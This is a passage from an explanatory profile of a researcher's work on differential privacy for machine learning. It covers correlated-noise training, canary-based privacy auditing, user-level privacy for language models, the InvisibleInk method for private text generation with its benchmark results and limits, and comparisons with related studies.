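The function $S(\omega)$ describes how strong the noise is at frequency $\omega$, and both integrals run over all frequencies from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The first integral accounts for the privacy requirement, under which suppressing some frequencies requires more noise overall. The second measures the noise that reaches the model, to which slow fluctuations, with $\omega$ near zero, contribute the most. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the integrals is smallest when $S(\omega) = |1-\eta-e^{i\omega}|$. The corresponding coefficients are again those of the series for $\sqrt{1-x}$, but with the coefficient for noise of age $k$ multiplied by $(1-\eta)^k$. This extra factor appears because gradient descent gradually removes old noise by itself.

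For linear regression with $d$ input features, the error due to the noise at a fixed privacy level is, up to constants,

$$\text{independent: } \eta d \qquad\qquad \text{correlated: } \eta^2 d_{\text{eff}} \log^2\frac{1}{\eta\mu}.$$

Here the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ measures how many directions the data vary substantially in. It is the sum of the variances in all directions, scaled so that the largest is 1, and μ is the smallest of these scaled variances. If there are 1,000 features and the variance is 1 in one direction and 1/1,000 in the other 999, the effective dimension is just under 2. In directions with little variance, gradients are too weak to push the parameters back after noise moves them, so independent noise builds up there, while correlated noise largely cancels itself out. The researchers also proved that no other choice of coefficients can do better by more than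 the logarithmic factor.

These formulas assume that training runs forever and doesn't clip gradients, so the algorithm they describe is not private. A second result shows a similar advantage for private training with a finite number of steps, but only if the gradients stay below the clipping limit.

The researchers also tested the damped coefficients with user-level privacy on a language model trained on posts from Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions. At ε = 8, the model was 25.3 percent accurate, about one percentage point less than without privacy. At ε ≈ 2, it was 23.6 percent accurate, compared with 22.6 percent for DP-SGD. At smaller ε, DP-SGD can do better because choosing its data at random gives it extra privacy.

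Pillutla continued this work at IIT Madras. In *An Inversion Theorem for Buffered Linear Toeplitz (BLT) Matrices* (2025), McMahan and Pillutla showed that a BLT approximation of $\sqrt{1-x}$ is equivalent to one of $1/\sqrt{1-x}$. Training needs the series of $\sqrt{1-x}$ to generate the noise and the series of $1/\sqrt{1-x}$ to determine how large the noise must be. The 2024 paper had already given formulas for converting between the two.

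The 2025 monograph is a tutorial that Pillutla wrote with eleven co-authors. The calculations above assume that each person's data appears in only one step. The monograph also covers the case where it appears in more than one, which requires a more complicated analysis of the noise. With user-level privacy, this case arises even if the steps use different emails by the same person.

### Auditing

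A privacy guarantee may not hold if the proof or the software contains a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues found such a case in 2022, when their tests showed that a model with a claimed ε of 0.21 had a true value above 2.79. According to Pillutla's slides, they had to train 200,000 models to establish this.

In a standard audit, the auditor designs a conspicuous training example, called a canary, and trains many models with it and many without. The auditor then guesses for each model whether the canary was in the training data, for instance by checking whether the loss on it is unusually low. The definition of differential privacy implies

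$$\varepsilon \ge \log \frac{\text{true positive rate} - \delta}{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

If the auditor guesses "yes" for 60 percent of the models with the canary and 5 percent of those without it, and δ is negligible, ε must be at least log 12, or about 2.5. Because both rates are estimates, the auditor has to allow for a margin of error. This margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models, so halving it takes four times as many models.

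In *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023), Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues plant several canaries in each model's training data so that one training run provides several tests. Comparing models trained with 16 fixed canaries to models trained with none would not work, because the two datasets would differ in 16 examples and differential privacy guarantees only a bound of 16ε for that difference.

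The researchers instead compared training with $K$ canaries to training with $K-1$, and drew all the canaries at random from the same distribution. The auditor can test a model for each canary in its training data, and can test a model trained with $K-1$ canaries for any number of new ones. A new canary is statistically interchangeable with the one left out, so the auditor doesn't need a separate model for each. To justify this, the researchers extended differential privacy to random datasets and proved that the extended definition, Lifted Differential Privacy, is equivalent to the ordinary one.

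The $K$ tests on a model are slightly correlated because all the canaries affect the same model. If the tests were independent, the margin would shrink with $1/\sqrt{nK}$, as if the auditor had trained $K$ times as many models. To account for the correlation, the researchers estimate from the data how often the tests succeed together and adjust the margin. About $\sqrt{n}$ canaries worked well, but adding more eventually makes the audit less effective, since each one adds randomness that makes the others harder to detect.

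In simulations where the "model" was just a noisy sum, the method reduced the number of trials by a factor of 4 to 16. The savings were smaller for actual models, which classified shopping records or images of clothing. They averaged a factor of 2.3 with canaries in the training data and 3.0 with canaries inserted directly as random gradients. Pillutla's slides mention 200 models instead of 1,000, a reduction the method achieved in some settings, such as a linear clothing classifier with random gradients at ε = 16. With the average savings, an auditor would need about 330 to 430 models instead of 1,000.

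All these models had example-level privacy. The method also works in principle for other units of data, but the experiments did not test it on users. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, concurrent work by Steinke and colleagues, also uses random canaries and needs only one model. Its margins are based on the worst case, while those of Pillutla and colleagues adapt to the measured correlations.

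### User-level privacy for large language models

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues wrote that algorithms with user-level privacy existed for small models in federated learning but did not yet scale to large language models. One obstacle was a lack of public datasets that group text by author or source. Pillutla helped Charles, Mitchell, Garrett and Michael Reneer create such datasets, including FedC4 and FedBookCO. According to his slides, these datasets are 10 to 30 times as large as the largest earlier ones.

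A paper at the 2025 SaTML conference on secure machine learning then applied user-level privacy to fine-tuning, with models of about 0.5 billion parameters and data from about 100,000 users. It compared picking random examples at each step with picking random users. Choquette-Choo and colleagues mention that other researchers had used DP-SGD to fine-tune models with around 100 billion parameters by 2023. However, DP-SGD in its usual form protects only single examples.

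The 2025 fine-tuning experiments used independent noise. Google had trained production models with correlated noise by then, but correlated noise is harder to combine with Adam, a popular training algorithm for language models. Adam rescales each step according to earlier gradients, so subtracting noise at a later step doesn't exactly cancel the noise added earlier.

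## Work at IIT Madras since 2024

### Teaching and applied projects

The Wadhwani School was new when Pillutla joined it. IIT Madras founded it in 2024 to bring together faculty from different areas of data science and AI. Pillutla's CV lists four people he began mentoring that year: Vinod and three students. The Centre for Responsible AI funds Vinod's fellowship and publishes the group's software for private text generation.

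Pillutla's elective, Privacy in AI, ran from July to November 2024, according to *DA 5001 / DA 6400* (2024), and again from January to May 2026. It covers differential privacy with full proofs, attacks that reconstruct training data, and newer topics such as copyright and "unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. In *DA 5001 / DA 6336* (2026), the page for the later course, Pillutla lets students use language models for everything except exams if they disclose the model, the prompt and how it helped. He doesn't grade the theory homework, but students take a short paper quiz in class on variants of its problems.

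In slides from about 2025, Pillutla lists several applied projects as "ongoing". One aims to detect tuberculosis with privacy-preserving AI, which requires a model to learn from several kinds of data, some public and some private. Another aims to generate synthetic data for detecting financial fraud and for text-to-speech systems. Synthetic data can help when real data is unbalanced, as in fraud detection, where there are few real cases of fraud to learn from. The Centre also lists Saakshya, a project with IIT Jodhpur on detecting deepfakes with several cooperating AI agents. The slides give no results for the first two projects, and the Centre's page about Pillutla lists no paper from Saakshya.

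His published work from these years is mostly about privacy, including the monograph and the inversion theorem on correlated noise. According to IIT Madras, the paper on deception by AI agents appeared in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

### InvisibleInk

*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) protects the documents a language model is given when it generates text, whereas Pillutla's work at Google focused on protecting the data a model is trained on. Suppose a hospital wants to share realistic discharge summaries with researchers without releasing real ones. It could give a language model some real summaries and ask for similar ones, but the model might copy a patient's details. Removing the names first is not enough, because the remaining details can still identify someone. The same risk arises when a chatbot looks up confidential records to answer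 a question.

The hospital could also fine-tune a model with differential privacy, but this takes a lot of compute for large models. InvisibleInk, which the three researchers presented at NeurIPS 2025, leaves the model unchanged and makes the choice of each token private.

A language model gives every token $y$ in its vocabulary a score $\phi(y)$, called a logit, and draws the next token with probability

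$$Q(y) = \frac{e^{\phi(y)/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{\phi(v)/\tau}}.$$

A higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. The formula is the same as in the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007 and which is a standard way to pick an item from a list with differential privacy. Suppose that removing a document changes no logit by more than $s$. The numerator and denominator then each change by a factor of at most $e^{s/\tau}$, so the probability of any token changes by a factor of at most $e^{2s/\tau}$, which is differential privacy with ε = 2s/τ. Because the model already draws its tokens at random, the algorithm doesn't need to add noise and only has to keep $s$ small.

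Amin and colleagues had done this in 2024 by clipping every logit to a range from $-C$ to $C$. But the logits mostly reflect general knowledge of language, such as that "the patient was" often precedes "admitted". A range wide enough to preserve this knowledge weakens the privacy guarantee, even though the knowledge contains no information about any patient.

InvisibleInk also runs the model without the document. This gives public logits, which already contain the general knowledge, and the algorithm clips only the difference between the private and the public logits:

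$$\phi_{\text{pub}} + \text{clip}_C(\phi_{\text{priv}} - \phi_{\text{pub}}).$$

For example, let the public logits of two tokens be (2, 1) and the private logits (5, 1). The difference is (3, 0). Clipping it at 1 gives (1, 0), and adding the public logits gives (3, 1). At a temperature of 1, the first token has a probability of 73 percent without the document, 98 percent with it and 88 percent after clipping. Clipping the private logits at 1 would give (1, 1), making the first token less likely than without the document. Amin and colleagues shift the logits before clipping, which helps, but in a test on medical text a limit of 1 still made all tokens almost equally likely. In the same test, a limit of about 1 on the differences left more than 95 percent of them unchanged, while clipping the logits directly required a limit of about 8.

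The second way to reduce the privacy cost is to average over $B$ documents:

$$\bar\phi = \phi_{\text{pub}} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \text{clip}_C(\phi_i - \phi_{\text{pub}}).$$

Replacing one document with an empty text changes each logit by at most $C/B$. With $C$ = 1 and a temperature of 1, if there is only one document, it can change a token's probability by a factor of up to 7.4. If there are ten, each can change it by a factor of at most 1.22. Averaging preserves the effects that the documents share. If all ten raise a token's logit by 1, the average rises by 1, but if only one does, the average rises by 0.1.

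Averaging takes $B + 1$ runs of the model for each token, one per document and one without any. The privacy cost also grows with the length of the text. For $T$ tokens it is

$$\rho = \frac{T C^2}{2B^2\tau^2},$$

where ρ is a measure of privacy loss that converts to ε. The user chooses ε, the length and the number of documents, and the formula gives the clipping limit. For ε = 10, δ = 10<sup>-6</sup>, 500 tokens and a temperature of 1, the limit is roughly 1 with 15 documents and 9 or 10 with 127. A method that works with a limit of 1 therefore needs far fewer documents, and far less computation, than one that needs a limit of 8.

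Each document contributes to only one synthetic text, so generating a thousand texts has the same ε as generating one. But if each text uses seven documents, a thousand texts require 7,000.

The last component improves the quality of the generated text. Language models usually sample only from the $k$ most likely tokens, because the tens of thousands of unlikely ones together come up often enough to spoil a text. Choosing the top $k$ by the private logits would violate differential privacy, because a single document could move a token into the list and raise its probability from zero to a positive value. Choosing them by the public logits avoids this problem but can exclude specialist words that are common in the private documents.

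InvisibleInk starts with the public list and adds every token whose public logit is within $2C/B$ of the cutoff. This covers any token that a single document could have lifted into the top $k$, and in practice it adds only about ten tokens. A word to which the public model gives very low probability at that point still can't appear.

### Results and limits

Vinod and colleagues tested the method on documents from three datasets: 311,000 hospital discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV-Note, 1.9 million Yelp reviews, and 1,013 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each experiment used at most about 128,000 documents, and most experiments used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The table gives MAUVE scores in percent for 1,000 synthetic discharge summaries. The researchers adapted AdaPMixED, an earlier method for predicting single tokens, to longer texts.

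| Method | Documents per text | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvisibleInk | 7 | 66.9 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| InvisibleInk | 31 | 69.2 | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| Amin and colleagues | 63 | no text | no text | 68.9 |
| Amin and colleagues | 127 | no text | 69.5 | 70.1 |
| AdaPMixED | 127 | 59.2 | 69.9 | over 36 hours |

InvisibleInk did slightly better with eight runs of the model per token than the method of Amin and colleagues did with 128. The researchers summarize the reduction in computation as eightfold or more. The comparison favored the older method, because they calculated its privacy loss as if one document had half its true influence.

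The benefit of using the private documents at all is less impressive. TinyLlama scored 68.6 percent when it wrote discharge summaries without seeing any real ones. Using seven real documents for each generated text raised the score by about three points at ε = 10. At ε = 1, even 31 documents made no clear difference. An ε of 10 is also a weak formal guarantee, since it allows one document to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000.

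The researchers also trained a classifier on 500 synthetic Yelp reviews to recognize the type of business and the star rating, which had 50 possible combinations. It was right 33 percent of the time when trained on InvisibleInk's reviews and 29 percent when trained on those of Amin and colleagues. Vinod and colleagues warn against relying on such tests, because poor text can pass them if it contains the right keywords. AdaPMixED's reviews were mostly under 30 tokens long, yet the classifier trained on them recognized the type of business 57 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

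AugPE, a method that needs only ordinary access to a chatbot, did worse on the medical data but was competitive on Yelp in preliminary tests. InvisibleInk needs access to the logits, which many commercial models don't provide. It also needs a trusted party that can read all the original documents.

The guarantee covers single documents, so it is weaker for a patient with several discharge summaries. Pillutla worked on this gap between example-level and user-level privacy at Google, and the paper leaves it to future research.

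*SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private text generation, raises a broader doubt about methods that don't use fine-tuning. Its researchers reimplemented an older method that switches between public and private predictions and tried to recreate PsyTAR, a medical dataset. The published settings produced no coherent text, and with looser settings the method used up its privacy budget before generating enough text. They concluded that such methods suit only synthetic datasets much smaller than the original. They did not test InvisibleInk, whose privacy loss can be set in advance, but it too produces at most one text for every $B$ documents.

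### Protecting marked words

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2026), in *DP-Fusion*, protect selected words within a single document. Their method paraphrases a document, such as a doctor's note, after a program has marked the sensitive words and sorted them into groups such as names and dates. The language model reads one version with all marked words blanked out and further versions that each reveal one group. For each group, the algorithm mixes the two resulting sets of token probabilities:

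$$\lambda\, p_{\text{private}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{public}}.$$

The method chooses the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the public probabilities, and then averages over the groups. If the model gives "January" a probability of 90 percent when it can see the dates and 10 percent when it can't, the mixture with λ = 0.1 gives it 18 percent. With $m$ groups, the model runs $m + 1$ times per token, and these runs can happen in parallel.

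According to Thareja and colleagues, DP-Fusion's paraphrases had one sixth of the perplexity of those from related methods, which did not include InvisibleInk. DP-Fusion rewrites one document and keeps its unmarked content, while InvisibleInk writes new texts that resemble many documents. DP-Fusion's guarantee also depends on what is marked as sensitive. If the program doesn't mark a patient's unusual combination of symptoms, the paraphrase can reveal who the patient is. InvisibleInk limits the influence of the whole document, so nobody has to decide which words are sensitive.

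### Language quality and factual accuracy

Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five models on interviews about how someone died, book summaries and Reddit posts about mental health. For the three models they discuss in detail, texts generated at ε = 1 were 43 to 83 percent shorter than texts from the same models without differential privacy. The paper's percentages are higher because they are relative to the shorter length. The texts also had more grammatical errors and a less varied vocabulary. A classifier trained on synthetic book summaries identified the genre 9 to 10 percent of the time, down from 31 to 40 percent.

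These findings concern only private fine-tuning. InvisibleInk doesn't retrain the model. Under strict privacy, its output approaches what the model would write without the documents, so the text should stay fluent even when it no longer resembles the documents.

Pillutla co-authored a study of factual accuracy, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI that were newer than the model's original training data. The model then wrote its own articles under the same titles, and a second model checked each claim against the original Wikipedia article.

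On the AI topics, 37.7 percent of the claims were correct without privacy, 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8. GPT-J had scored 32.9 percent before it was given any of the articles. The difference at ε = 16 was not statistically significant, but human reviewers who compared 30 pairs of articles at that setting also found more unsupported claims with privacy.

Private training from scratch lowered scores more. VaultGemma, a model trained this way with ε = 2, scored 39.5 percent on the science topics, compared with 50.4 percent for a similar model trained without privacy. GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019 and can't have been trained on the articles, scored 39.1 percent.

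Differential privacy is meant to hide what appears in only one example, so some loss is expected, but the models wrote false statements in place of the facts they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more tokens, which makes wrong ones more likely. It can also stop a model from learning facts that appear often. In a test with invented facts, GPT-2 learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data.

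The study covers training and leaves private retrieval to future work, so it doesn't show that InvisibleInk makes models less accurate. But its privately fine-tuned models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one while making more false claims, which exposes a gap in how Vinod and colleagues evaluated InvisibleInk. They relied on perplexity, MAUVE and a count of medical terms, none of which measures factual accuracy. The gap may matter little for synthetic discharge summaries, which describe no real patient, but it would matter for a chatbot that answers questions from medical records, because clipping pulls each answer toward the one the model would produce without the records.

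### The AI2050 project

Pillutla's AI2050 project extends this work to fine-tuning and reasoning, and to models that handle several kinds of data. Schmidt Sciences says the project aims to ensure that sensitive information "provably cannot be leaked". Differential privacy is a weaker guarantee, because it only limits how much a person's data can change the probability of a leak. The InvisibleInk paper and the study of factual accuracy acknowledge funding from the program.

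AI2050 assigns each project to one of ten "hard problems", and Pillutla's comes under "Assurance". *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* (Manyika, 2023) describes this problem as fixing shortcomings that cause harm or erode public trust, such as those in privacy, security and factual accuracy. Controlling increasingly powerful AI is a separate problem on the list. *ten hard problems*, a commentary on the list, describes assurance as "worst-case performance". Differential privacy fits this description well because its bound must hold even for the person with the most unusual data.

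The announcements of the 2025 fellowships give only the combined total for all 28 fellows. The support for Surbhi Goel, another early career fellow, includes money for exceptional computing needs and annual meetings with other fellows, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn assistant professor named AI early career fellow* (2025).

### Stated aims and views

In his note to prospective students, Pillutla says he wants to use mathematical tools to solve practical problems in sensitive fields such as health care. In his slides, he describes the same goal as a combination of theory, state-of-the-art performance and "real-world applications", and names health care and the public good as areas of interest. His public statements concern privacy, robustness and these benefits, and don't address catastrophic risks from AI or take a position on how governments should regulate it.

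He and his co-authors are most specific about the limits of their own methods. Vinod and colleagues call efficient, provable privacy key to trustworthy AI, but warn that a formal guarantee can make people overconfident if the software has errors or the settings are wrong. They describe differential privacy as "a powerful but narrow tool" that can only be one part of a safe system. Ramesh and colleagues go further and urge caution about using differential privacy where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine and law, until researchers better understand when it leads to false statements.
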